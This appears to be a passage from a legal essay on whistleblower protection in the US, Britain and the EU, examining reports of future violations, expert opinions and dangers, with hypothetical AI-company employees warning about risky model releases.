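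The engineer's best reply is that a reasonable mistake about the law is enough, as it was in *Contreras*. Many people without legal training think that negligence is against the law. But Contreras had an official's advice to support his mistake, and an engineer with only a general sense that recklessness must be illegal would have a weaker case.

### General duties to keep people safe

A general duty clause is a better basis for a report because it forbids something. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. California's Labor Code also requires employers to provide a safe workplace. These duties apply even where no detailed regulation covers the hazard.

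In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), for example, a killer whale had killed a trainer, and the government cited SeaWorld under the federal clause for letting trainers work too close to the whales during shows. A federal appeals court upheld the citation, although no regulation dealt specifically with killer whales. A trainer at a California park who had reported the same danger could have named a statute.

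However, the clause protects only employees, not the audience. An AI model that might help strangers make a biological weapon puts the developer's staff in no more danger at work than anyone else, so the clause does not make releasing it illegal. Some general duties protect the public. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires facilities that handle extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards of an accidental release and take steps to prevent one. A similar duty for AI developers would let their employees report a serious danger as a violation of law, even if no regulation described that particular danger.

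### Deceptive and unfair business practices

Laws on business conduct already apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and California has its own laws against misleading advertising and unfair competition. These are statutes, so section 1102.5 covers reports that a company has violated them. If a developer tells customers that outside experts tested its model for dangerous abilities, and an employee knows that nobody did, the employee can report that claim as deceptive. Sarbanes-Oxley does not list these consumer protection laws, but it does list wire fraud, and an employee of a public company might reasonably believe that an online lie told to obtain customers' money was wire fraud.

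The employee needs a statement specific enough to mislead someone. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague, but "we completed all the tests in our safety plan" is a factual claim that the employee can show to be false.

The ban on unfair practices could cover a danger even if the company has not lied about it. In 1984 the Federal Trade Commission found that International Harvester had acted unfairly, though not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately that its gasoline tractors could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the fuel cap. Under the definition that Congress added to the act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

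An employee who reports a hidden danger to a product's users can therefore plausibly argue that the company is breaking the law. The argument is harder to make about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the potential victims are not the company's customers, and the company would point to the model's benefits for everyone else.

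## Reports of violations that have not yet happened

A warning is most useful before anyone has broken the law, while the employer can still cancel a shipment or finish a missing test. But a worker who speaks up that early may have no violation to report. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of conduct that "constitutes" a violation, and California's section 1102.5 protects information that "discloses" one, but neither phrase mentions future violations.

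Suppose a company plans to release an AI model in four weeks. The law requires it to publish a safety report by the day of release. SB 53 has a similar rule for frontier developers. Nobody has started the report, and the head of product has told the team in writing that they will launch without it. An engineer tells her manager that this would be illegal, and the company fires her the same week. The company still has time to obey the law, so whether she has a claim depends on how the whistleblower statute treats planned violations.

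### Violations already under way

The rule least favorable to her comes from *Livingston v. Wyeth Inc* (2008), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

Mark Livingston oversaw training at a Wyeth plant in North Carolina that made vaccine components. Wyeth had told the FDA that it would have a new training system in place by September 30, 2002. In July, Livingston concluded that the plant could not be ready for an internal audit at the end of that month. He wrote to managers that saying otherwise would give false information to auditors, including the FDA. By his account, the site director threatened to fire him and hinted that he should hide the problems, so he filed a formal complaint. Wyeth fired him in December, a few days after he threatened to have the police remove the human resources director from a holiday lunch.

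Two of the three judges ruled against him. They held that because the statute uses the present tense "constitutes," he needed a reasonable belief that a violation had happened or was in progress. A belief that one would happen "upon some future contingency" was not enough. They took this rule from *Jordan v. Alternative Resources*, a 2006 race discrimination case that the same court overruled in 2015 in *Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau*. *Boyer-Liberto* did not involve Sarbanes-Oxley, so *Livingston* may still bind trial courts in those states, but its legal support is now weaker.

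Judge Michael dissented. He agreed that pure conjecture should not count, but he would have protected an employee who reasonably believed that "a plan was in motion" to break the law or that a violation was likely. He also read the record very differently. Repeated audits had found the plant's training far behind, and Wyeth's own investigator had found supervisors recording employees as trained for tasks they had never learned. On those facts, some of the wrongdoing had already begun.

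The majority also stressed that Livingston's fears never came true because, in its account, the plant met the September deadline. Michael thought the plant had missed it. Either way, what happened in September has little bearing on what Livingston could reasonably have believed in July, and a plant may meet its deadline because someone complained.

Livingston might still have lost under a looser test. Wyeth would have defrauded its shareholders in the way he feared only if the plant missed the deadline, the company failed to arrange an acceptable extension, managers lied about it to the FDA, and the company misled investors about something important to them. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be 24 percent. Safety workers who rely on a fraud statute will often face a similar series of steps.

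The engineer would face one too, because a missing safety report is not on the Sarbanes-Oxley list. Suppose her company has publicly traded shares and plans to tell investors that the report is complete. Under *Livingston*, she probably has no violation to report until the company tells them. The rule therefore gives the company a reason to fire her before it tells investors, when doing so is legally safer than it would be afterward.

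### Violations that are likely

The U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board took a different view in *Sylvester*, its 2011 decision about the drug-trial nurses. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Sylvester wins at ARB in a victory for all whistleblowers* (2011), an employee does not have to wait for a violation to happen if they reasonably believe it is likely. The board applied the same rule in *Barrett v. e-Smart Technologies*, where it upheld a $1.2 million award, according to the Whistleblower Law Blog's *ARB Again Holds that SOX Protects Employees Who Warn of Future Wrongdoing*. The Third Circuit agreed with the board in *Wiest*, so an employee who gives an early warning has a better case in Pennsylvania than in Virginia. Other courts may go either way, because the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* means they no longer have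 to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

The board did not say how probable a violation must be to count as "likely," but British tribunals have. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers information tending to show that someone "is likely to fail to comply" with a legal obligation, and the leading case on that phrase is *Kraus v Penna*. According to Edwards, in *Public interest disclosures*, Kraus was a consultant helping a company with a reorganization when he advised one of its directors that the planned redundancies could breach employment law. The company stopped using him, citing his appearance, demeanor and lack of enthusiasm. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected his claim because "likely" meant more probable than not, and Kraus had believed only that there was a risk of a breach, depending on what the company eventually did.

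*Kraus* also required the legal obligation to actually exist, but the English Court of Appeal overturned that part of the decision in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). The court said that the word "likely" does not imply "that the whistle-blower must be right," as quoted in the law firm Thompsons' *Babula v Waltham Forest College*. A British worker must therefore reasonably believe that a breach is more probable than not, but that belief can be wrong.

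The 50 percent threshold itself remained in force, and an Employment Appeal Tribunal judge applied it in *Ian Ritson v Milan Babic Architects Limited* (2024). During the pandemic, Ritson's firm furloughed its staff under a scheme in which the government paid most of their wages while they did no work. When his boss asked about a project, Ritson texted that he was not allowed to work and that "if we break the rules" the firm might have to repay the money. The firm made him redundant the following week. Ritson later said he had worried that the boss might ask other staff to break the rules, and the judge called this a mere possibility or risk. He would have lost anyway, because the lower tribunal had accepted that the firm chose him for being one of its two best-paid employees.

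Livingston, Kraus and Ritson all phrased their warnings conditionally, with an "if" or a "could." This is tactful because it lets a boss back down without admitting anything, but it also makes the breach sound less likely than the employee may think it is. The engineer would do better to write "we are going to release this without the report" than "if we released this without the report, we would have a problem."

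The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 appears to set a higher threshold. Article 5(2) covers breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur." A 60 percent chance would satisfy the British test but may not be "very likely." The article also covers "reasonable suspicions," so a worker does not need firm proof. Member states may protect more than the directive requires, but Germany kept the "very likely" threshold in its 2023 law.

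None of these tests depends on how serious the violation would be. It is much more important to report a 30 percent chance that a company will sell a vaccine without a legally required trial than a 95 percent chance that it will file a form two days late. Yet the "likely" and "very likely" tests both protect the worker who reports the form and not the one who reports the vaccine, at least if the second worker estimates the odds correctly.

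### Violations that are imminent

For federal employees, the main question is how close the violation is to happening. In the Federal Circuit's *Reid v MSPB* (2007), Robena Reid, an economist at the Federal Transit Administration, said that a manager had told her to write a document justifying a contract for a large company without competitive bidding. She told three managers that this would violate federal purchasing rules. She later lost her permission to work from home, among other things, and claimed retaliation. An administrative judge dismissed the case, partly because the agency had never carried out the plan.

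On appeal, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal, holding that a reasonable belief that a violation is "imminent" is enough. It approved an earlier ruling in which the Merit Systems Protection Board asked whether the potential wrongdoing was "real and immediate." The board had reasoned that an employee who had to wait for the violation would have to choose between speaking without protection and sharing responsibility for what happened. The court added that the government gains more from a chance to prevent illegal conduct than from a chance to clean up after it. This is a good answer to the reasoning in *Livingston*, because a rule that removes protection when the violation never takes place also removes it from employees whose warnings prevented the violation.

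But the court also said that a "mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" of something illegal does not justify a whistleblower complaint, because managers and staff have to be able to discuss options, including bad ones. Whether a discussion has become an instruction depends on the facts. Reid's case could continue because she said that she had received an instruction.

If the engineer worked for a federal agency that was releasing the model, the message from the head of product would look like an instruction too. Four weeks is probably soon enough, though the court did not give a number of days. If someone had only wondered in a meeting whether the report was necessary, the engineer would have a weak case. "Imminent" is also a poor standard for slow projects. If an employee learns of a firm decision to break the law in two years, the threat is real but not immediate, even though two years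 would be ample time to stop it.

### Expected violations in California

California's courts have said little directly about reports of violations that a worker only expects. An employer could argue that section 1102.5 does not cover these reports, because the legislature used the words "would result in" a violation in subdivision (c), on refusals, but not in subdivision (b), on reports.

The decisions lean the other way. In *Green*, the aircraft parts case, the state's highest court required only "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity. The prosecutor in *Ross* spoke up while the murder case was still pending and his office could still drop it. In *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived the section 1102.5 claim of an environmental consultant who had objected to instructions for a report that he thought would break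 federal rules. The dispute was mostly about whom he had told and whether objecting was part of his job, so the case only modestly supports the idea that an illegal instruction is enough.

The engineer has two other arguments in California. Section 1102.5 covers workers whose employer believes they "may disclose" information, so she could say that the company fired her because it expected her to report the release once it happened. She could also refuse to take part in the release. Subdivision (c) protects refusal only if the activity would be an actual violation, and releasing the model without the report would be one. When the law is this clear, a worker who warns the company is safer if she also refuses to take part.

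The table assumes that each whistleblower law otherwise covers her and her subject. For Sarbanes-Oxley, it also assumes the planned lie to investors.

| Whistleblower law | How probable the breach must be | How near it must be | The engineer, four weeks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley in the Fourth Circuit | Past or in progress | Already begun | Probably no protection |
| EU directive | Very likely | No stated limit | Protection if the decision looks firm |
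| British law | More probable than not | No stated limit | Protection if she reasonably thinks the company will skip the report |
| Sarbanes-Oxley in the Labor Department | Likely | No fixed period | Protection if the lie to investors is likely |
| Law for federal employees | Real, with no percentage | Imminent | Protection if a manager has given the order |
| California's section 1102.5 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably protection, and more surely if she refuses to take part |

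### A breach in the future and a law in the future

All of these tests require that the law already exist. The British statute refers to an obligation "to which he is subject," so "likely" describes the failure to comply, not the obligation. A company that releases a model without a safety report today is not breaking any law, even if the engineer is certain that the legislature will soon require one. Such predictions can also be wrong. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after both houses of the legislature had passed it.

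Reports about a law that has passed but is not yet in force are an intermediate case. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. An employee of a large frontier developer who complained in December 2025 that the company had no safety framework would not have been reporting a violation, because SB 53 did not yet require a framework. If she had said that the company would still have none in January, she would have been predicting a violation of a law whose wording and starting date were already fixed. A test based on likelihood could cover her.

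*Babula* illustrates the difference. Babula, an American lecturer at a London college, heard from students that a colleague had taught religion to the Muslims in a business class and told them he wished for a September 11 in London. Babula took this for incitement to racial hatred and contacted the CIA and the FBI. The first tribunal thought the conduct was at worst incitement to religious hatred, which was not yet an offence. It became one in October 2007, seven months after the Court of Appeal revived his claim, but the change did not matter because his claim rested on his belief about existing law. Another lecturer who reported the same remarks as something that would soon be a crime could not have relied on that crime, just like the technician who knew that the garden spray was legal.

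Many warnings about AI, including those in the June 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, resemble that colleague's report. A researcher may correctly predict that her company's next model will help untrained people make a pathogen, but she has no future breach to report unless some law forbids the release. A law that requires a safety report would let her object to a plan to skip it, but the company would comply with that law by publishing an accurate report, even if it then released the model.

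## Facts, opinions and predictions in protected reports

Many warnings about AI are judgments or forecasts rather than facts. California's section 1102.5 protects employees for "disclosing information," and whistleblower statutes in Britain and Wisconsin also use the word "information." Employers have argued, sometimes successfully, that an opinion is not information.

Whistleblower statutes require information so that somebody can check it. According to *Whistling to no avail* (Lewis and Bowers, 2018), the British statute is meant both to protect workers who raise the alarm and to give information to someone better placed than the worker to investigate. Britain's discrimination law, by contrast, protects a bare allegation unless it is false and made in bad faith. A restaurant owner can check a cook's report that the freezer has been off since Sunday, but learns only the cook's opinion from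 a complaint that the kitchen is a disgrace.

### From allegations to factual content

The British cases began with a quarrel at an insurance broker where Michael Geduld and his two fellow directors held equal shares. The other two removed him from the board. After about a month of negotiations, his solicitors sent a letter proposing a settlement. They wrote that the others had treated him unfairly as a shareholder and that he would very likely win in court, but they gave almost no details. The company dismissed him immediately. He had worked there for less than a year, too short for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, so he argued that the letter was a protected disclosure.

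An employment tribunal agreed with the claimant, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal did not. In *Cavendish Munro Professional Risks Management Ltd v Geduld*, decided in August 2009 but usually cited from the 2010 report, it held that giving information means conveying facts. For example, telling a hospital's managers that "the wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives them information, while telling them that they are not complying with health and safety requirements only makes an allegation.

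The result was reasonable, because the letter was part of a negotiation and gave the directors very little to investigate. But the hospital example led some tribunals to treat statements as either information or allegations, although a statement can be both. The sentence about cleaning gives information, and it is also an allegation if the hospital denies that the wards are dirty.

The distinction between information and allegation could produce strange results. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova*, a broker told her managing director that it was wrong of him to trade under her name without identifying himself. Lewis and Bowers recount that the appeal tribunal thought this alone might have been only an allegation. But she had also said that her clients disliked him pretending to be her, and the tribunal accepted that as information. Yet the impersonation seems as much a fact as the clients'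 annoyance.

A higher court had the chance to correct this in Karen Kilraine's case. Kilraine managed projects to raise school standards for the London borough of Wandsworth. In December 2009 she complained in a letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me" without describing most of them. The following June she emailed the human resources officer that her line manager had not supported her when she reported a safeguarding issue (a concern about children's welfare) at a school. According to Kilraine, the manager said she couldn't comment because she was never there during the school day. The council suspended Kilraine over claims that she had made unfounded allegations, and made her redundant the next year after a cut in government funding.

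In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the employment tribunal rejected a letter and an email because it thought they contained allegations instead of information. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sales said the tribunal had asked the wrong question, since an allegation can also be information. He said a report needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing in the statute. The setting can supply some of that content. If a nurse takes a manager to a ward, points at needles lying around and says that the hospital is breaking safety rules, the manager can see what the nurse is referring to.

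Kilraine still lost. Her letter was too vague, because "inappropriate" could mean almost anything. Her email contained enough facts, but they did not point to a breach of law. Her lawyers relied on statutes that required the council to "make arrangements" for protecting children, and one unhelpful manager does not show that it had none. Her evidence also did not suggest that she had any legal duty in mind when she wrote the email.

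Lewis and Bowers think that the new test could still deny protection to people who raise an alarm for the first time. They imagine a nurse who tells managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk, asks for an urgent meeting and asks not to work with the doctor until then. The nurse leaves out the details for fear that the managers will not keep them confidential. A tribunal might find too little factual content in the nurse's report. Lewis and Bowers would accept that the nurse has at least given information about a concern, and then ask whether the nurse could reasonably believe that the information tended to show a danger. Their approach seems better, because people often raise a concern briefly and expect to explain it later.

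### When an opinion is information

British tribunals have accepted that some opinions count as information. In *Royal Cornwall Hospitals NHS Trust v Watkinson*, a chief executive told his board that, in a barrister's opinion, it would be unlawful for the trust to move a hospital service without consulting the public. The appeal tribunal treated that opinion as information.

In *Western Union Payment Services Ltd v Anastasiou* (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered whether an employee's forecast counted as information. Western Union had told investment analysts that it expected to add 10,000 retail locations in Europe by the end of 2010. In April 2010 it had slightly fewer than 1,000. An internal investigator later asked Anastasiou, a senior salesman, about the target. He put the chance of meeting it at 30 percent with the existing sales force, or 70 percent if the company outsourced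 sales. Western Union argued that this was only his opinion of a business strategy. The tribunal held that it was information, because he was describing the sales position from his own knowledge. But it overturned the findings of retaliation because there was no finding that the managers involved knew what he had said.

Anastasiou's forecast qualified because it concerned something the company had already done. If the company was unlikely to meet the target, it had given the analysts too favorable a picture. By contrast, in *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2010), an employee told his manager that he was disgusted by some of the company's proposals. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that this was information about his feelings, but his disgust could not reasonably suggest that the company was likely to break the law.

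### Professional opinions in American cases

Joell Schigur headed the public integrity bureau at Wisconsin's Department of Justice. In April 2008 her boss told a staff meeting that state agents would guard the attorney general at the Republican National Convention. She emailed him and two colleagues that using state resources at a political event might violate state law, and attached an official bulletin on political activity. A month later she got a bad evaluation, after seven good ones in a row, and the department demoted her. It never sent the agents to the convention.

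In *Department of Justice v. Department of Workforce Development* (2015), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against the employee by three votes to two. Her lawyer had said at the hearing that the "information" was her belief that the plan was illegal. The court held that an opinion alone about whether government conduct is lawful or appropriate is not information. Her email also contained facts, but the recipients already knew them, so she had not "disclosed" them.

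Justice Ann Walsh Bradley pointed out in dissent that Schigur had given specific facts to support her concern, including that the attorney general would be off duty and representing his party. The dissent is more convincing because, under the majority's approach, an employee can hardly make a protected objection to a plan the boss has just announced. The boss already knows the facts, and everything the employee adds is opinion. California and Britain avoid this problem. The California Supreme Court protected the nightclub bartender even if her employer already knew about her unpaid wages, and the British statute covers drawing someone's attention to facts they already know.

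Federal employees may report dangers as well as breaches of law, but their reports must be specific and detailed. An administrative judge explained this in *Emmenegger v. Department of the Interior* (2022), a Merit Systems Protection Board case in which a research microbiologist proved that her agency had removed her in retaliation for whistleblowing. The judge repeated an example from the history of the federal law. The law protects an engineer at a nuclear regulator who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who says that the agency is not doing enough to protect the environment.

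Both statements are opinions. The engineer's is about a particular system that other people can inspect, and anyone can see what might happen if it failed.

A real EPA case ended much like the imaginary one. Dr. Etzel, a pediatrician and epidemiologist, directed the agency's Office of Children's Health Protection and helped develop a national strategy on lead (*Etzel v. EPA*, Federal Circuit, 2024). She publicly criticized the agency's plan to reduce lead in drinking water as inadequate. The Federal Circuit held that federal whistleblower law did not protect her (Rodriguez, 2024, *EPA Doctor Not A Whistleblower For Slamming Lead Plan*). She was highly qualified to judge the plan, but expertise alone does not make criticism of a policy a report of wrongdoing.

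A specific warning can also fail because the harm seems too remote. Government Executive's *Legal Briefs* (1999) describes the case of Herman, a Justice Department employee who said his agency was not following procedures to protect suicidal prisoners. A federal appeals court found the possibility of harm too speculative. The ruling is harsh, because prisons have suicide watches for the very reason that some prisoners may die without them.

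Scientists are in a stronger position if they can report that someone suppressed their work. The House Whistleblower Office's *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing* notes that federal law protects certain disclosures about censorship of research, analysis or technical information. A scientist who says a supervisor deleted a paragraph about infant deaths is reporting an event, and an investigator can confirm it without deciding whether the paragraph was correct.

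### What the legality requirement adds

Under a law that covers danger, the reactor engineer has to infer a danger from the facts, while under a legality requirement the engineer also has to infer that a rule was broken. In *Korshunova*, the appeal tribunal said that believing conduct is wrong is not enough, because something can be immoral, undesirable or contrary to guidance without being illegal.

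An English court has held that a worker's belief that a report is in the public interest can be reasonable for reasons the worker thought of only later. Lewis and Bowers argue that a worker who believed that the conduct was illegal should likewise be able to rely later on a different law from the one they had in mind.

A forecast of harm is even harder to connect to a breach, because the harm has not happened and may not violate any rule if it does. Suppose an engineer predicts that a footbridge will collapse within ten years. If a regulation requires the owner to replace cables that have lost a tenth of their thickness, and these have lost a fifth, her measurements show a breach without the prediction. Without such a rule, the prediction does not show a breach, however good her evidence is.

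### One AI warning written three ways

Suppose a biologist who tests models for a large frontier developer in California is worried about the next release. She could put her warning to her manager in any of these ways:

- As a test result: "Last week, 14 of 20 volunteers with no biology training used the model to write a workable plan for growing a dangerous virus. Only 2 of 20 managed it with a search engine."
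- As an expert judgment: "This model gives beginners serious help with biological weapons, and our safeguards won't stop them."
- As a prediction: "If we release this model, someone will use it to kill thousands of people."

The test result is information, since it records what happened and when, and the company can check it. But section 1102.5 also requires a suspected breach. There could be one if the company's safety framework ruled out releasing a model with such a result and the company was going ahead with the release anyway, which would violate SB 53. If no rule applies to the result, she is in the same position as Kilraine, whose email contained enough facts but no breach.

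The expert judgment is less clearly protected. In Britain she could cite *Anastasiou*, because she is speaking from her own knowledge of the tests. Wisconsin's court might call it an opinion about whether the release is appropriate. Under section 1102.5, the main problem is again the lack of a rule, but her judgment may link the test result to a rule where one exists. For example, a framework might forbid the release of any model that gives beginners "serious help" but specify no score. The figure of 14 out of 20 would then show a breach only if someone with the right training said that it amounted to serious help.

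Her judgment could also contradict something the company has said. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company had announced that the model added almost no risk, she could report that statement as false. The company would probably reply that its other experts had honestly read the results differently.

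The prediction is the least likely to be protected. Section 1102.5 would almost certainly not protect it on its own, because it describes neither an event nor a rule that the company is breaking. If she worked in a federal agency, she would face the objection that defeated Herman. British law also covers likely danger to health or safety, which is easier to show than likely deaths, but her sentence gives no facts to support even that. It would have a better chance of protection if, as in *Anastasiou*, it showed that the company had misled investors about the risk.

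She would be safest putting the test result and her judgment in the same message, along with any law she thinks the release would break. Adding the prediction would help little in court and would give the company an excuse to call the whole message speculative, but the prediction may be the sentence most likely to make her manager stop the release.

### Whether the law should protect expert judgment

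The main reason to protect the employee's judgment is that the facts mean little without it. A manager who reads that 14 of 20 volunteers succeeded may not know whether this is alarming or normal. Even the number depends on expertise, because a biologist had to decide which plans were workable. The manager may also have had the results for days, in which case the employee can add only her interpretation. If the law protected only her reporting of the numbers, the company could fire her for explaining them.

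Such judgments are harder for a court to test than facts are. A judge can find out how many volunteers succeeded, but would need experts to say whether the model's help was serious, and they might disagree. The court does not have to decide which expert is right, however, because the question for federal employees is whether a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

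A bigger worry is that ordinary disputes could become legal claims. Researchers at an AI company may argue every week about what a test shows, and most of them are not blowing the whistle. If each argument counted as a protected report, almost anyone the company later dismissed could point to one, and the company might have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Managers might respond by holding fewer of these discussions or keeping them out of writing, which would make the company less safe.

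A sensible compromise is to protect an expert's judgment if the expert also gives the main facts behind it. This rule would cover the biologist who attaches her results but not a colleague who says only that the release feels rushed. The rule would be too strict for the nurse who wants a meeting before giving details, so the law should require less at that stage. Lewis and Bowers suggest that a first alarm might need less information than a report made after the worker has had a chance to explain.

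## Why public employees are protected for more kinds of report

An expert's judgment that something is dangerous helps the expert most in court when the law protects reports of danger even if nobody has broken a rule. In the United States, such laws cover most government employees but far fewer private-sector employees.

### What federal employees may report

Robert MacLean, the air marshal, relied on section 2302(b)(8) of title 5. It forbids officials to punish a federal employee or job applicant for disclosing information that the person reasonably believes is evidence of one of the following:

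1. any violation of any law, rule or regulation
2. gross mismanagement
3. a gross waste of funds
4. an abuse of authority
5. a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Only the first item requires a breach. The list comes from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, though lawyers usually call this law the Whistleblower Protection Act, after a 1989 statute that strengthened it. The original list was slightly broader because it covered "mismanagement", which Congress narrowed to "gross mismanagement" in 1989.

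A case from before the 1978 act shows why the extra items matter. In 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a management analyst for the Air Force, told a congressional committee that a new transport plane, the C-5A, could cost about $2 billion more than planned. The Air Force later eliminated his job. Overspending by $2 billion is not necessarily a crime, so a law that protected only reports of illegality might not have helped him.

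The federal list mainly covers the government's own conduct. In *Aviles v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled against a tax agent who had accused ExxonMobil of tax fraud, because the act does not cover purely private wrongdoing. A government scientist who tests a company's AI model and finds it dangerous may therefore need to show that the agency was also at fault, for instance by ignoring the result.

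Sarbanes-Oxley, a fairly typical private-sector statute, has no counterpart to the last four items. To be protected, an accountant at a public company who reports that managers are wasting large sums has to connect the waste to fraud or to a breach of an SEC rule.

### The same contrast within California

California's section 1102.5 covers public and private workers, but state employees also have a separate law, which begins at section 8547 of the Government Code. It protects good-faith reports of "improper governmental activity," which includes violations of state or federal law, of the governor's executive orders and of mandatory policies in the State Administrative Manual. The term also includes conduct that is "economically wasteful" or involves "gross misconduct, incompetency, or inefficiency."

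State employees may also report a condition that "may significantly threaten the health or safety of employees or the public," if they do so to get it fixed. This test looks easier to meet than the federal one, since a threat can be significant without being very specific.

Suppose the state and a private company run campsites on opposite banks of a river. Both put tents on low ground that floods without warning, and no rule forbids it. A worker at each site tells the manager that a family could drown there, and both workers lose their jobs. The state worker has a claim under section 8547, but the company's worker has one under section 1102.5 only if she reasonably believed that the arrangement was illegal.

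### Whether the reasons fit a dangerous product

The simplest reason for the difference is that the public owns government agencies and pays for them. The legislature's explanation of section 8547 describes state employees as conducting "the people's business." Public ownership is a good reason to protect reports of waste and bad management in government. If a chain of bakeries buys ovens it never uses, however, the money belongs to the owners, who can replace the manager or sell the business.

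The use of public money is a weaker reason for treating public and private employees' reports of danger differently. A House committee report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists post *Bill to Strengthen Whistleblower Protections Advances*, said that disclosures by government employees and contractors can save billions of dollars and even lives. Whose money is saved depends on who employs the whistleblower, but lives are worth saving whether the employer is public or private.

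Another reason is that government workers already had more job security and more freedom to speak. An agency generally needs a work-related reason to remove a career employee who has completed probation. The First Amendment also limits what public employers, but not private ones, can do to their staff. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had fired a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The US Supreme Court ruled for the teacher without requiring him to show that the board had broken a law.

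The Court limited those speech rights in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), holding that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That would exclude most reports by a government safety tester. Agencies can also demand secrecy. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reports that Virginia Democrats proposed new protections while the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding non-disclosure agreements.

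This history explains why a broad whistleblower law was a smaller change for government employers, but not why private workers should have less protection. If anything, an at-will employee with no constitutional claim needs the statute more.

Another argument for protecting more kinds of report by public employees is that agencies have no competitors. A driver who distrusts the state licensing office cannot get a license from a rival. A company that behaves badly may lose customers and investors, and regulators may intervene. People injured by a product can also sue its maker, but the federal government is often immune from lawsuits over its policy choices, even careless ones.

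This argument works well for a restaurant with rude waiters but less well for an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Customers can't avoid a danger they don't know about, and Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, with too little information about safety practices and testing before release. Most potential victims would not be customers, and competition may push a company to release the model sooner.

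The owners have a reason to avoid a disaster, but limited liability caps their losses. If a company worth $20 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most 2 percent of that. Lawsuits can't recover more from them, and usually come after the injury. Regulators can act earlier, but only if they have the information and a rule to enforce. A report of a lawful danger is most needed where they have neither.

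Agencies also write many of the rules they work under, so if the law protected only reports of illegality, they could influence which of their own failures employees could safely report. The largest frontier developers are in a partly similar position, because they write the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to follow. The reasons for treating public and private employees differently therefore support leaving ordinary corporate waste to a company's owners, but they give much less support to denying protection to reports of serious danger to outsiders.

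### Private companies with federal contracts

Congress has already extended a version of the federal list to many private workers. Section 4712 of title 41 covers employees of contractors and grant recipients of civilian agencies, and section 4701 of title 10 does the same for the Defense Department and NASA. When enacted in 1986, the defense law protected only reports of a "substantial violation of law related to a contract." In 2008 Congress replaced that requirement with a longer list that included reports of danger.

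Both statutes now cover the same five categories of report as the law for federal employees, but in four of them the report must concern federal contracts, grants or money. The table gives the wording of section 4712, with examples of what an AI company's employee might report.

| Category | Link the text requires | Possible report at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| "gross mismanagement" | "of a Federal contract or grant" | Nobody is in charge of securing a system built for an agency |
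| "a gross waste" | "of Federal funds" | The company bills an agency for months of computing it never needed |
| "an abuse of authority" | "relating to a Federal contract or grant" | A manager arbitrarily stops the testing that an agency ordered |
| "a violation of law, rule, or regulation" | "related to a Federal contract" or grant, including the bidding | The company lies about test results to win a contract |
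| "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | None stated | A model on sale to everyone gives beginners serious help with a deadly virus |

Read literally, the provision in the last row protects any employee of a federal contractor who reports a serious public danger to the right person, even if the danger comes from a product the government never bought. If a frontier developer is a federal contractor, the biologist who tests its models would be protected even if she reported no breach of law and didn't hold one of the jobs that SB 53 covers.

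The wording favors her. Under the reading rule from *Sylvester*, "related to a Federal contract" would modify only the words just before it, not the danger category. The defense statute is clearer because it lists danger as a separate item. But her employer would say that Congress was regulating federal contracts and that the literal reading goes too far. Under that reading, a fireworks maker that also sold paper clips to a federal office would have to accept reports about its fireworks from every employee. A court might well find that result surprising enough to require some connection with the contract.

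She would also have to show that she works for a contractor, which section 4701 defines as someone awarded a "contract" with an agency. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced a $200 million award to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, but the award was an "other transaction agreement," which procurement law treats separately from ordinary contracts, so it may not qualify. If she worked for OpenAI's main company, she would also face the objection that the award went to a different legal entity. She could reply that the main company is a subcontractor because it supplies the model. Each of these arguments could succeed, but an employee who has to win all of them is taking a considerable risk.

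The statutes also protect a contractor's employee only when she reports to certain people, including members of Congress, inspectors general, federal contract officials, law enforcement and people at her company responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. Reporters are not on the list. According to Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, a November 2026 executive order told agencies to consider ending the contracts of companies that don't notify the White House of requests from Congress and follow its instructions on what to withhold. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so an employee who writes to a senator on her own initiative is still protected, but her company may be more anxious to stop her.

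### The 2026 contractors bill

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would strengthen both statutes. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Representative Burlison said the housing department's inspector general had found that a lack of protection discouraged contractors from coming forward.

The bill keeps the five categories but changes who is protected. It would cover contractors themselves as well as their employees, so a small firm that tests AI models for an agency could have a claim if it lost the work for reporting a danger. It would also cover former employees who reported before they lost their jobs.

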